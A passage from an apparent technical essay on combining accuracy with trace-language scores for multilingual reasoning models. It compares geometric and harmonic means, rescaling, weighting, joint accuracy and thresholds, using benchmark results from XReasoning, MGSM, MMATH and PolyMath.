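The second calculation also determines whether the prefix improves Skywork-OR1-32B. The prefix adds 4.1 points of on-language rate for each point of accuracy lost, so it raises the index whenever the exchange rate is below 4.1. The break-even rate is similar for three other models, at 4.0 to 4.6. It is 6.1 for Distilled-R1-32B and 17.9 for the smallest model, which had little accuracy to lose. At any accuracy weight up to 0.80, the prefix, a single translated sentence at the start of the trace, therefore counts as an improvement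 for all six models.

### Geometric and harmonic means

An obvious repair is to make compensation more expensive as a score gets worse. Two standard averages do this:

Geometric: G = A^w × T^(1 − w)

Harmonic: H = 1 ÷ [w/A + (1 − w)/T]

With equal weights, the geometric mean is the square root of A × T. The harmonic mean is 2AT ÷ (A + T), the formula used for the F1 score for detectors.

The exchange rates come from asking which small changes leave the index where it was. For the geometric mean, it is easiest to take logarithms first, since ln G = w ln A + (1 − w) ln T. Small changes dA and dT cancel out when w·dA/A + (1 − w)·dT/T = 0. Rearranging, one point of accuracy is worth this many points of trace score:

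Geometric exchange rate = [w ÷ (1 − w)] × (T ÷ A)

The same steps for the harmonic mean, starting from 1/H, give:

Harmonic exchange rate = [w ÷ (1 − w)] × (T ÷ A)²

The rate now depends on the model. At equal weights, for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the prefix, T ÷ A is about 32, so a point of accuracy is worth 32 points of on-language rate under the geometric mean and over a thousand under the harmonic. For Skywork-OR1-32B under the plain instruction, whose weaker score is its on-language rate, a point of accuracy is worth only 0.73 and 0.54 points respectively. (These are rates for small changes, and they shift as the scores move.)

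Using a geometric or harmonic mean fixes the worst result, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the prefix drops from sixth place to last under both. Even with a perfect on-language rate, its 2.7% accuracy would limit it to 16.4 on the geometric mean and 5.3 on the harmonic mean. The prefix raises the arithmetic index for all six models, the geometric mean for four, and the harmonic mean only for Skywork-OR1-32B, so whether the prefix is a good idea depends at least as much on the choice of average as on the data.

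The geometric mean also suits trace scores with arbitrary units, because multiplying every T by the same positive constant never changes the ranking. It therefore doesn't matter whether a rater's grades run from 0 to 4 or from 0 to 100, whereas an arithmetic index would give T far more weight on the larger scale.

Neither average removes the need to choose w. Skywork-OR1-32B with the prefix ranks first for accuracy weights between 0.04 and 0.72 under the geometric mean, and between 0.01 and 0.64 under the harmonic mean. At an accuracy weight of 0.75, the arithmetic index gives a different winner from the other two means.

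Both averages are also sensitive to small changes near zero. In the Telugu run, going from 100 to 250 training examples raised accuracy from 0.2% to 0.8%, and the geometric mean doubled, from 4.5 to 8.9. If the model tried each of the 60 AIME problems once in each of eleven question languages, it went from about one right answer to about five. A model with no right answers gets zero however good its traces are, which may be what the evaluator wants, but one lucky guess then visibly raises its score.

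All of these averages use only a model's totals, so Skywork-OR1-32B under the plain instruction would get the same index whether its correct answers and on-language traces fell largely on the same questions or on entirely different ones.

### The Human Development Index

In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index (HDI), which ranks countries on life expectancy, schooling and income, from the arithmetic mean of three rescaled components to their geometric mean (Anand, 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). The purpose was to make the components less interchangeable. *An Oddity in the Human Development Index* (Urzúa and Vilbert, 2024) gives the same reason for the formula, which is still in use.

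In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) objected to how the index's new formula traded off its components. The formula had greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries compared with rich ones, and it valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. He thought most users would not realise this. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* points out that the official reports had never discussed how much income the index treats as equal to a year of life.

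The reason is that the geometric exchange rate depends on the ratio of the two scores. In a hypothetical poor country that scores 0.5 on life expectancy and 0.2 on income, a small gain in life expectancy is worth an income gain 0.4 times its size (0.2 ÷ 0.5), with both measured on the index's own scales. In a rich country that scores 0.9 on both, the figure is 1. Under the arithmetic mean, it was 1 in both countries. The geometric formula was meant to stop countries from neglecting their weakest component, but it also lowered the value placed on a year of life wherever income was low.

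A geometric index of accuracy and on-language rate (the share of traces in the user's language), calculated separately for each language, would do something similar. Suppose a model's on-language rate is 90% in both German and Telugu, but its accuracy is 50% in German and 5% in Telugu. A point of on-language rate is then worth 0.56 points of accuracy for German speakers and 0.06 for Telugu speakers. One can defend this on the grounds that a readable trace is worth less when it leads to a wrong answer. But Telugu speakers also have more errors to catch, and an evaluator who picked the geometric mean because it seemed stricter may not have meant to give trace language less weight where accuracy is low.

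The formula also lowered scores, because a geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the gap grows as the numbers become more uneven. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) changed only the type of average and found a sizeable downward revision for countries with low scores, a disproportionate number of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Readers who compared scores from before and after 2010 could easily have mistaken the formula's effect for a change in the countries themselves.

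Ravallion proposed an alternative to the HDI with more reasonable trade-offs. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that the family of indices he favoured has more sensible trade-offs, but finds that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. I think the most useful lesson for anyone scoring reasoning models is that an index can have more sensible trade-offs and still produce less sensible rankings.

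An evaluator has to check a formula's exchange rates between accuracy and interpretability separately from the rankings it produces, because one can look reasonable while the other looks absurd.

### Rescaling

Before averaging, index builders often rescale each score so that they all vary by a similar amount. Otherwise, a score that varies little has little effect on the index. For example, the five models that Emmons and colleagues graded were only 2.6 points apart on legibility. In an equal-weight index without rescaling, legibility could add at most 1.3 points to the difference between two models, and the differences in their index scores would come almost entirely from accuracy.

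Min-max rescaling subtracts the lowest score in the group and divides by the range, so the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. Standardisation, or z-scores, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Both change the exchange rate without touching the published weights. Under min-max, if R_T and R_A are the ranges of the two scores, one point of accuracy is worth:

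[w ÷ (1 − w)] × (R_T ÷ R_A) points of trace score

If the five models' accuracies spanned 40 points, one point of legibility would count as much as about 15 points of accuracy at equal weights. Changing the rater to Gemini 2.5 Flash would reduce this to about 6 points, because the legibility range with that rater was 6.28 points. The OECD handbook warns about this stretching of narrow ranges and considers it worse under min-max than with z-scores, though extreme values strongly affect z-scores too.

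The other problem is that the range depends on which models are in the group. In this invented example, the accuracy weight is 0.6, and model Z joins a leaderboard that had only X and Y.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Trace score (%) | Min-max index before Z | Min-max index after Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 98.0 | 60 | 60 |
| Y | 60 | 99.0 | 40 | 88 |
| Z | 20 | 98.5 | – | 20 |

Y has overtaken X even though neither model has changed. Z's poor accuracy stretched the accuracy range from 10 points to 50, so Y's 10-point deficit shrank from the whole range to a fifth of it, while its one-point lead on the trace score still counted as the full range. Adding Z also reverses the order under z-scores. Adding a fourth model with 50% accuracy and a trace score of 60% would put X back in front under min-max, 99 to 88. Without rescaling, X leads Y throughout, 81.2 to 75.6.

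*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) tested language models on performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Google's T5 scored 67.2 for performance, while a baseline that always gives the most common answer scored 32.4. A weighted average of z-scores still ranked the baseline higher, 0.10 to −0.07, because T5's memory use was such an outlier.

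One remedy is to fix the ends of the scale in advance. Accuracy and the on-language rate are percentages, which already run from 0 to 100, so there is good reason not to rescale them.

### Choosing the weights

Ma and colleagues' leaderboard re-ranks the models when users change the weights, so an engineer working with a small device can put more weight on memory. The default score, called the Dynascore, converts the other metrics into points of performance, using exchange rates calculated from the models being ranked. To find the rate for a metric, the method sorts the models by performance, divides the change in the metric between each model and the next by the change in performance, and averages the absolute values of these ratios. It then divides the metric by this average. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other metrics share the rest.

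On the XReasoning results for AIME, this procedure makes one point of accuracy worth 31.6 points of on-language rate. Skywork-OR1-32B under the plain instruction comes first by a wide margin, even though the two weights are nominally equal. About half of the 31.6 comes from a single pair of configurations with nearly identical accuracies, 17.4% and 17.2%, because dividing by such a small difference produces a very large rate. Ignoring accuracy gaps of 0.2 points or less would lower the figure to 11.2. Ma and colleagues concede that a higher cut-off than theirs could be justified, and they describe the default as only a starting point. A more basic problem is that the method measures how the two scores happen to differ among current models, which may have little to do with what a user would accept.

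The Dynascore also lets high scores on some measures offset low scores on others, sometimes with odd results. On sentiment analysis, a simple model called FastText scored 53.3 for performance and a baseline that always gives the same answer scored 35.9, but the baseline came out slightly ahead overall, 57.94 to 57.39. Its answer never changes when someone alters a name or introduces a typing error, so it gets full marks for fairness and robustness. A trace score could raise a model's total in the same way, since a model can write flawless Bengali without solving anything.

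The rates change as models are added, so Ma and colleagues ask anyone who quotes a Dynascore to state the dataset, the weights and the date.

The Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses fixed, published weights, a more conventional approach. It does not score reasoning traces, but it does combine accuracy with a second quality. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* (version 5.0.1, November 2026), the index averages nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. One evaluation, a test of factual knowledge, contributes two numbers: accuracy, with 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate, with 5%. A model can therefore make up for losing one point of accuracy on that test by lowering its hallucination rate by two points. Because the weights are published, readers can see this 2-to-1 rate and dispute it.

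The index also includes an evaluation of office work scored in Elo points, a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts these to a fixed scale by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, and freezes each model's value when the model joins. Adding new models therefore can't change the order of old ones through this component, which avoids the problem with X, Y and Z. With a 15% weight, 100 Elo points add as much to the index as 7.5 points of accuracy on the knowledge test, which is hard to see from the list of weights.

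Artificial Analysis revised the weights in its index in January, June, September and October 2026. In June the heaviest component, at 20%, was a test of professional tasks called GDPval-AA (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By October the index no longer included it. The 2 to 1 rate between accuracy and hallucination stayed the same throughout. Some revision is unavoidable as models master the older tests, but it means that a model's index can change even though the model is the same.

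Another way to set weights is to begin with cases where the right order is obvious. In *FM-Bench*, a test in which a model runs a simulated football club for twenty seasons, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) add up three quantities: honours won (H), value added to the club (V) and the value of the squad (M). When all three are positive, a completed run scores:

18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

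Wang and colleagues state that their weights are calibration constants, not derived values. They tuned the weights on simple scripted players before scoring any model, and kept only adjustments that ranked a random player below an idle one, the idle player below a sensible script, and that script below one with access to hidden information. Applying the same idea to XReasoning would rule out any arithmetic index in which a model with 2.7% accuracy beats one with 44.8%, so the accuracy weight would have to be above 0.56. This narrows the choice of weights considerably but still leaves two possible winners.

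Their formula is also a compromise between the averages above. A weighted sum of logarithms ranks models exactly as a geometric mean does, but the 1 inside each logarithm prevents a zero on one quantity from cancelling the others. Returns still diminish, so a club's first league title adds 17.7 points, its second 8.7 and its third 5.9.

### Whether to publish one number

The OECD handbook describes a long-running dispute over whether to combine indicators into a single figure or just list them. Supporters of combining them argue that a single figure can capture something real and gets attention that a table of indicators wouldn't. Opponents object mainly that the weights are arbitrary.

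The complaint is fair, but leaving the trace score out of a ranking doesn't avoid the choice of a weight. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy is an index with w = 1, so no improvement in the traces can make up for even the smallest loss of accuracy. Few people would defend that trade-off if they had to state it explicitly. Equal weights are a choice too, and according to the handbook, builders may often use them because they lack evidence for, or agreement on, anything else. An explicit weight at least gives critics a specific choice to dispute. It also helps a developer who has to pick one of fifty versions of a model and can't discuss each one.

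The more serious objection is that a combined score hides how a model fails. At an accuracy weight of 0.56, the small model that solves almost nothing gets the same index as the large one that rarely uses the requested language. A user would want to know which model they were getting, and the two failures need completely different remedies. Publishing A and T next to the index solves this for readers who look at them, but people often share rankings without the accompanying scores.

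For some users, no exchange rate between accuracy and readability is right. A doctor who may act only on reasoning she has checked gets nothing from a more accurate model whose traces she can't read. The handbook says that neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean is suitable in such cases, and it points to methods that use only the order of the scores on each criterion. An index makes most sense for a fairly uniform group of users who would trade some accuracy for readability and have been asked at what rate.

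The weights people choose depend on how they are asked. In one method from the handbook, experts distribute a budget of points among the indicators by importance. But the weights will act as exchange rates, so it would be better to ask how many correct answers in a hundred a user would give up to have ten more traces in their own language. Someone who would give up two has an exchange rate of 5 traces per correct answer and an accuracy weight of 0.83, even if they would have called accuracy and trace language equally important.

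### Sensitivity to the weights

Nobody can establish the correct weight, so it is sensible to test how much the results depend on it. The OECD handbook distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which varies all the sources of uncertainty together and records how far each ranking moves, from sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much of that movement comes from each source. The sources include the choice of indicators, how they are rescaled, the weights, the type of average, and errors in the data.

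With only two scores, much of this needs no simulation. The crossing points calculated earlier cover every weight on AIME. The GPQA and MGSM results from Qi and colleagues provide a check. The table gives the accuracy weights at which the leader in the arithmetic index changes.

| Benchmark | Distilled-R1-32B with prefix leads | Skywork-OR1-32B with prefix leads | Skywork-OR1-32B, plain instruction, leads |
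|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | below 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.81 | above 0.81 |
| GPQA | below 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.82 | above 0.82 |
| MGSM | below 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.82 | above 0.82 |

The upper crossing point is almost the same on MGSM as on AIME, even though the prefix lowers Skywork-OR1-32B's accuracy far less on MGSM. The plain instruction already worked much more often on these easier problems, so the prefix improves interpretability less as well as reducing accuracy less. The lower crossing point is far less stable. On MGSM, the two models with the prefix tie at 85.25 when the weights are equal, and they differ by only 0.2 points on either score, so any ranking of the two reflects noise.

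The crossing points are more informative than the share of weights for which a model wins, because readers can compare them with their own weight. Skywork-OR1-32B with the prefix wins on AIME for 66% of all possible weights, but using this figure assumes that every value of w is equally plausible. A reader who thinks in exchange rates would spread their uncertainty quite differently, because the half of the scale from 0.5 upwards covers exchange rates from 1 to infinity.

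The choice of trace scores can matter as much as the weights. An evaluator who gives equal weight to accuracy, the on-language rate, legibility and coverage has set the accuracy weight at 0.25, perhaps without noticing.

The scores themselves also contain error. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the three repeat training runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos. That difference moves an equal-weight index by nearly 4 points, and second and third place on AIME are only 2.3 points apart. Errors in the trace score matter most where an index gives it the most weight. At low accuracy weights, Distilled-R1-32B ranks first on AIME because its on-language rate is 2.1 points higher, which is about as large as a language detector's error can be.

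## Counting an answer only if its own trace passes

An index built from a model's two averages ignores which questions each success came from. Joint accuracy keeps track of this. For every question, the tester checks whether the answer is correct and whether the trace passes some test, such as being in the requested language. The question counts only if both are true. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let t be 1 for a trace that passes and 0 for one that fails. Over N questions, joint accuracy is:

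J = (c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c_N t_N) ÷ N

Each question earns credit only if the answer is right and its trace passes. A response earns nothing if it reaches a wrong answer through a flawless Bengali trace, or a right answer with its working in English. This suits a user like the doctor who may act only on reasoning she has checked.

The rule requires a pass-or-fail verdict on each trace. Language detection provides one, and a legibility grade could too, with a pass mark of, for example, 3 out of 4. Grading only the traces that led to a correct answer, as Emmons and colleagues do, would not change the score, because wrong answers score zero anyway. OpenAI's g-mean² can't be calculated for a single trace, so it can't be used with this rule.

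### How far two averages determine the joint score

Let A be accuracy and T the share of traces that pass. Every question that counts towards J also counts towards A and T, so J can't be higher than the smaller of the two. For the lower limit, consider the questions on which the model succeeded in at least one respect. Adding A and T counts the double successes twice, so the share of such questions is A + T − J. This can't exceed 1, which means that J is at least A + T − 1. It can't be negative either, so:

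max(0, A + T − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(A, T)

On AIME, Distilled-R1-32B under the plain instruction had an on-language rate of 46.3% and an accuracy of 25.5%. Its joint accuracy could be anywhere from zero, if no correct answer came with a trace in the requested language, to 25.5%, if every correct answer did. The lower limit is zero because the two rates add up to less than 100%.

Multiplying the two averages gives a single figure, 11.8%, but it is right only if correctness and trace language are unrelated across questions. The exact relationship is:

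J = A × T + cov(c, t)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if answers with traces in the requested language are correct more often than the others, and negative if they are correct less often. The product on its own ranks models in the same order as the equal-weight geometric mean, so it adds nothing to the indices already described.

The averages from XReasoning give these ranges for AIME.

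| Model | Condition | Lowest possible J (%) | A × T (%) | Highest possible J (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled-R1-1.5B | Plain instruction | 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Distilled-R1-1.5B | Prefix | 0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Distilled-R1-7B | Plain instruction | 0 | 8.4 | 17.4 |
| Distilled-R1-7B | Prefix | 0 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Distilled-R1-14B | Plain instruction | 0 | 11.1 | 27.2 |
| Distilled-R1-14B | Prefix | 10.3 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
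| Distilled-R1-32B | Plain instruction | 0 | 11.8 | 25.5 |
| Distilled-R1-32B | Prefix | 14.9 | 16.6 | 17.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Plain instruction | 0 | 8.6 | 27.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Prefix | 1.3 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | Plain instruction | 0 | 14.7 | 32.9 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | Prefix | 25.4 | 28.4 | 29.6 |

The averages show that Skywork-OR1-32B with the prefix beats every other model with the prefix, whatever the overlap. They also show that the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which the arithmetic index ranked sixth, can't score above 2.7% with the prefix. But they don't show whether the prefix raised or lowered joint accuracy for any of the six models. Skywork-OR1-32B would have done better without the prefix only if more than 77% of its traces in the requested language were right, compared with 44.8% of all its traces. That seems unlikely, though gaps of this size do occur.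 Settling this requires the results for each question.

### The MGSM re-evaluation

In *Learn Globally, Speak Locally*, Hwang, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) calculated joint accuracy question by question on MGSM, a set of grade-school word problems. MGSM's prompts, in ten languages, are meant to make a model reason in the language of the question, but the benchmark is usually scored on accuracy alone. Of the dozens of open models tested, several had joint accuracy far below their accuracy, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

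The clearest case is a model the researchers trained themselves. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult maths questions with worked traces in English. They trained a second version on the same material after translating it into the ten languages with Google Translate. They trained a third with M2A, their own method, which rewards a model for staying in the question's language and for following the steps of a reference solution.

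| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Accuracy (%) | On-language rate (%) | Joint accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7 | 99.0 | 58.1 |
| Trained on English traces | 66.7 | 31.0 | 21.9 |
| Trained on translated traces | 45.2 | 99.7 | 45.0 |
| M2A | 59.0 | 97.8 | 58.1 |

The version trained on English traces ranks first on accuracy and last on joint accuracy. In French, its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 79.6% while its joint accuracy fell from 62.4% to 4.6%. The standard MGSM score would have shown a large improvement, even though the model became much worse for a French speaker who needs to follow the working.

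M2A only tied with the original model overall, but it did better in some languages and worse in others. Joint accuracy rose from 65.6% to 80.4% in Russian and fell from 14.0% to 2.7% in Swahili.

For the version trained on English traces, multiplying average accuracy by the average on-language rate gives 20.7%. This is close to the true joint accuracy of 21.9%, but mostly by luck, because two opposing effects nearly cancelled out. German and Spanish were high on both measures and Swahili was low on both, which pushes joint accuracy above the product. Within most languages, however, answers were less often correct when the trace was in the requested language, which pushes joint accuracy below the product. In Bengali, 41% of answers with traces in the requested language were correct, compared with 70% of the rest.

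### A graded version: GeoFact-X

Hwang and colleagues applied a similar rule to their own benchmark, GeoFact-X. Its questions cover the history, politics, geography and culture of the United States, India, Japan, Kenya and Thailand, in English, Hindi, Japanese, Swahili and Thai. An AI judge grades each trace from 0 to 10 by comparing it with a human-verified reference trace. Logical structure carries 40% of the grade, key insights 30%, factual correctness 20% and the validity of the conclusion 10%. The grade becomes zero if a detector finds that the trace is in a different language from the question. The correctness of the final answer is scored separately.

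This makes the language test all-or-nothing while the rest of the grade stays continuous, so the average becomes harder to interpret. A reasoning score of 40% could mean that every trace was in the right language but mediocre, or that 40% were perfect and the rest were in English.

One of their experiments helps separate poor reasoning from use of the wrong language. They translated each model's output into the question's language, which should remove most of the zeros, and graded it again. The reasoning score of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose only from 23.9% to 27.6%. Unless translation badly damaged the traces, most of that model's low score came from poor reasoning. Translation did lower the share of correct answers, from 26.3% to 7.9%, probably because many translated names no longer matched the accepted answers.

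### LC&Acc on MMATH

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported accuracy and language consistency as separate scores in *MMATH*. Their benchmark has 374 problems in ten languages, 63 from competitions and 311 from MATH-500, a general maths set. They average the results by source, so the few competition problems make up most of the score.

*Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two scores on the same benchmark into its main metric, LC&Acc. A response counts if the answer is right and both the trace and the text of the final answer are in the question's language.

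On the Thai questions, DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of the full-size R1, had an accuracy of 71.04%, an on-language rate of 23.37% and a joint accuracy of 22.09%. Multiplying the first two figures would have given 16.6%, which is much too low, because nearly 95% of the responses that passed the language test were correct, compared with 64% of those that failed it.

This may be because the model stays in Thai on easy problems and switches to another language on hard ones, rather than because it reasons better in Thai. Luo and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Distilled-R1-32B, which was right on 22% of Thai questions when it reasoned in Thai and on 66% when it didn't. The product can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the model.

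The choice of metric also changes which model ranks higher. Averaged over the ten languages, DeepSeek-R1-0528 has an accuracy of 72.01% and a joint accuracy of 46.93%. M-Thinker-7B, a far smaller model that Zhang and colleagues trained with joint accuracy in mind, has an accuracy of 63.67% and a joint accuracy of 62.24%. M-Thinker-7B is much better for people who read only Thai or Vietnamese. Someone who also reads English would probably prefer DeepSeek-R1-0528, because joint accuracy excludes correct answers that this person could have used.

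### Losing the requested language on harder problems

Joint accuracy is most useful where accuracy and trace language move in opposite directions, as they did when Shafique and Marchisio gave Distilled-R1-7B harder problems. They tested the model in eight of the 18 languages in *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 125 problems at each of four levels: school word problems, university exercises and exams, competition problems, and olympiad or research-level mathematics.

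They didn't calculate joint accuracy, but the limits derived above are enough for Bengali and Telugu.

| Language | Level | Accuracy (%) | On-language rate (%) | Possible joint accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Low | 47.5 | 97.9 | 45.4 to 47.5 |
| Bengali | Medium | 50.9 | 1.6 | 0 to 1.6 |
| Telugu | Low | 22.9 | 99.2 | 22.1 to 22.9 |
| Telugu | Medium | 41.9 | 11.7 | 0 to 11.7 |
| Swahili | Low | 4.5 | 89.9 | 0 to 4.5 |
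| Swahili | Medium | 35.7 | 1.9 | 0 to 1.9 |

In Bengali, accuracy rose by 3.4 points while joint accuracy fell by at least 43.8 points. The final answers changed language along with the traces. The share of final answers written in Bengali fell from 98.1% to 0.5%, so a Bengali speaker would often have been able to read only the numbers in the response. In Swahili, the model solved so few of the easy problems that joint accuracy could hardly fall.

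The rise in Bengali accuracy could be chance, since 3.4 points is about four problems out of 125. The rises of 19 points in Telugu and 31 in Swahili are too large to be chance. The switch of reasoning language probably explains part of them, but the two levels also contain different kinds of question. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary language makes up 97.4% of the text of PolyMath's low-level problems and only 43.5% at the medium level, where the rest is formulas. A model that reads Swahili badly has less to misunderstand in a question that is mostly formulas, and fewer Swahili words in the prompt may also make it less likely to continue in Swahili. Difficulty alone may therefore explain less of the change than it seems to.

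The collapse was also limited to some models and languages. Shafique and Marchisio define a breakdown as a drop of at least 30 points in language consistency from one level to the next. Of the five reasoning models they tested, only the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Distilled-R1 models had breakdowns in the language of their traces, each in five of the eight languages. Both stayed consistent in English and Chinese at every level, and the larger model's consistency in Russian fell only from 97.1% at the lowest level to 86.7% at the highest.

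A model may show no breakdown only because its on-language rate was low from the start. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had none, but it never reasoned in Arabic at any level. At the highest level, each of the five models had an on-language rate below 90% in at least five languages.

#### Difficulty weights

PolyMath's headline score gives more credit for harder problems. If a₁ to a₄ are the accuracies from the lowest level to the highest, difficulty-weighted accuracy is:

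(a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ + 8a₄) ÷ 15

Wang and colleagues weight one top-level problem the same as eight low-level ones because, under plain accuracy, a school exercise counts as much as an olympiad problem.

Applying the weights to accuracy makes the loss of Bengali even harder to see. The low level, where Distilled-R1-7B still reasoned in Bengali, contributes only a fifteenth of the score, and the medium level, where its accuracy was slightly higher, counts twice as much.

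The same weights magnify the loss when applied to joint accuracy. Across all four levels, this model wrote 26.2% of its traces for Bengali questions in Bengali, nearly all of them at the low level. Its joint accuracy must be between 11.4% and 13.6% with equal weights, but falls to between 3.0% and 6.2% with PolyMath's weights. Its weighted accuracy is at least 22%.

Whether this is too severe depends on the user. A university student would almost never get a Bengali trace from this model, but a pupil with school word problems nearly always would, and the weighted score barely reflects the pupil's case.

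### Strict tests and detector errors

Two papers can report joint accuracy for the same model but use different tests for whether a trace passes. Hwang and colleagues give each response one language label, so a mostly Thai trace can pass. Zhang and colleagues require the detector to find exactly one language, so a Thai trace with one foreign phrase can fail just as completely as a trace written entirely in English, although a Thai reader could follow only the first.

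The strictness of the test can matter a great deal. On MMATH, Luo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy for Distilled-R1-7B, 58.44% and 58.58%. But Luo and colleagues found that 45.31% of its traces matched the question's language, while Zhang and colleagues, who also required the final answer to match, got 25.58%. The stricter test probably accounts for much of the gap, although the two groups used different detectors and may have averaged the rates differently. Joint accuracy can't exceed the match rate, so the lower rate reduces the highest possible joint accuracy by almost 20 points for the same model.

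A strict test also fails long traces more often. If each sentence has a 1% chance of being flagged as containing another language, a 20-sentence trace passes 82% of the time and a 200-sentence trace passes only 13% of the time. Hard problems usually need longer traces, so the test could cause some of the apparent drop in use of the requested language on those problems. Requiring a minimum share of text in the requested language, like the 0.9 that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used for Greek, would make a trace less likely to fail because of a stray phrase.

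Detector errors have a worse effect here than in a separate language score, because each one can turn a correct answer into a failure or the reverse. If the detector wrongly fails a share f of the correct answers whose traces should pass, and wrongly passes a share p of those whose traces should fail, the measured score is:

(1 − f) × J + p × (A − J)

Luo and colleagues checked 100 of their detector's verdicts by hand and found 95% correct. If both error rates were 5%, the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would score 55.2% on MGSM instead of 58.1%, and the version trained on English traces would score 23.0% instead of 21.9%. The original model would still be well ahead, but two models a couple of points apart could switch order. Errors concentrated in one language are more serious, since they would look like the model failing speakers of that language.

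### Publishing all three numbers

A low joint score on its own doesn't show which half failed. In an extreme example, Hwang and colleagues trained a model on translated traces three times with different random seeds and tested each run on English grade-school problems. Joint accuracy averaged only 56.5%, evidently because one run never responded in English, not because the mathematics was mediocre. The on-language rate averaged 66.7% with a standard error of 33.3 points, which is what two runs at 100% and one at zero would produce. The two runs that responded in English would then have averaged around 85% joint accuracy.

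The remedy is to publish A, T and J together. These three numbers are enough to work out how often each combination of success and failure occurred:

- correct answer, trace passes: J
- correct answer, trace fails: A − J
- wrong answer, trace passes: T − J
- wrong answer, trace fails: 1 − A − T + J

Zhang and colleagues report all three, so their results for DeepSeek-R1-0528 on MMATH can be split this way. In this table, a response passes if both its trace and its final answer pass the language test.

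| Question language | Correct, passes (%) | Correct, fails (%) | Wrong, passes (%) | Wrong, fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.15 | 1.07 | 4.41 | 26.37 |
| Japanese | 65.75 | 7.25 | 4.69 | 22.31 |
| French | 42.44 | 29.98 | 2.28 | 25.30 |
| Thai | 22.09 | 48.95 | 1.28 | 27.68 |
| Vietnamese | 13.56 | 59.75 | 0.04 | 26.65 |

The language test lowered the score by almost nothing in English, nearly 49 points in Thai and almost 60 in Vietnamese (second column of figures). The model already had the right answers, so to recover those points it needed to stay in the user's language rather than improve its mathematics.

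The last column is more surprising because it barely changes between languages. Even in English, over a quarter of the weighted results fail both tests, and only about 4% of the responses that fail the language test have a correct answer. The length limit is a more likely cause than stray foreign phrases, which would hardly make answers wrong so consistently. If many of these runs reached the limit before the model gave an answer, their empty answers would contain no language to detect and would fail both tests. The on-language rate would then count some unfinished responses as language failures, and a longer limit might help more than training in Thai.

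The split also distinguishes wrong answers with readable working from those without it. Joint accuracy scores both as zero, but a user has a chance of finding the mistake only when the working is readable.

Accuracy, joint accuracy and the on-language rate can be combined this way only if all three cover the same questions with the same weights. In their PolyMath results, Zhang and colleagues weight accuracy and joint accuracy by difficulty, but their on-language rates appear to be plain averages over the 500 problems. For Distilled-R1-7B, they report 16.68% weighted accuracy, 6.22% weighted joint accuracy and a 32.91% on-language rate. About 10 points of the weighted accuracy therefore came from responses that failed the language test. Splitting the wrong answers by whether they passed that test would require an on-language rate with the same difficulty weights.

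## Minimum thresholds for a whole model

Joint accuracy tests the trace of one answer at a time. A gate tests the model once, on its overall trace score. The evaluator sets a minimum, t, and ranks by accuracy only the models that reach it:

maximise A among the models with T ≥ t

A model that passes the threshold keeps its full accuracy score, including correct answers whose traces the user can't read. With t at 95%, one trace in twenty can be in the wrong language without lowering the model's ranking. That is too loose for a doctor who must check every answer, but it suits a hospital that is buying one model for its whole staff and wants the most accurate one whose working they can nearly always read. Unlike joint accuracy, a minimum threshold can also be used with OpenAI's g-mean².

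### Gates and lexicographic rules

A strict lexicographic order ranks models by trace score and uses accuracy only to break ties. It behaves very differently from a gate. With the prefix on AIME, Distilled-R1-14B has an on-language rate of 95.9% and an accuracy of 14.4%, while Skywork-OR1-32B has 95.8% and 29.6%. The strict order ranks Distilled-R1-14B higher because its on-language rate is 0.1 points higher, even though its accuracy is 15.2 points lower. If accuracy came first, the trace score would rarely matter, because exact ties in accuracy are rare.

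A minimum threshold avoids this by reducing the trace score to pass or fail. All the models that pass tie on this first criterion, so accuracy decides between them.

Another repair is to treat small differences as ties. Shafique and Marchisio did this when they compared three methods of quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. In each of eight languages, they counted every method within one point of the best change in on-language rate as a joint winner. The result depended heavily on this tolerance. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the AutoRound method was a joint winner in one language at half a point, five at one point and seven at two points. A tolerance is also a threshold, so it needs the same justification as t.

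In multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with conflicting goals, a gate is known as the constraint method, which maximises one goal and sets a minimum for each of the others. No gain in accuracy can make up for a trace score below t, and once the trace score reaches t, raising it further earns no extra credit.

The method also measures how much the winner's accuracy falls as the threshold t rises. The winners on the AIME results are as follows.

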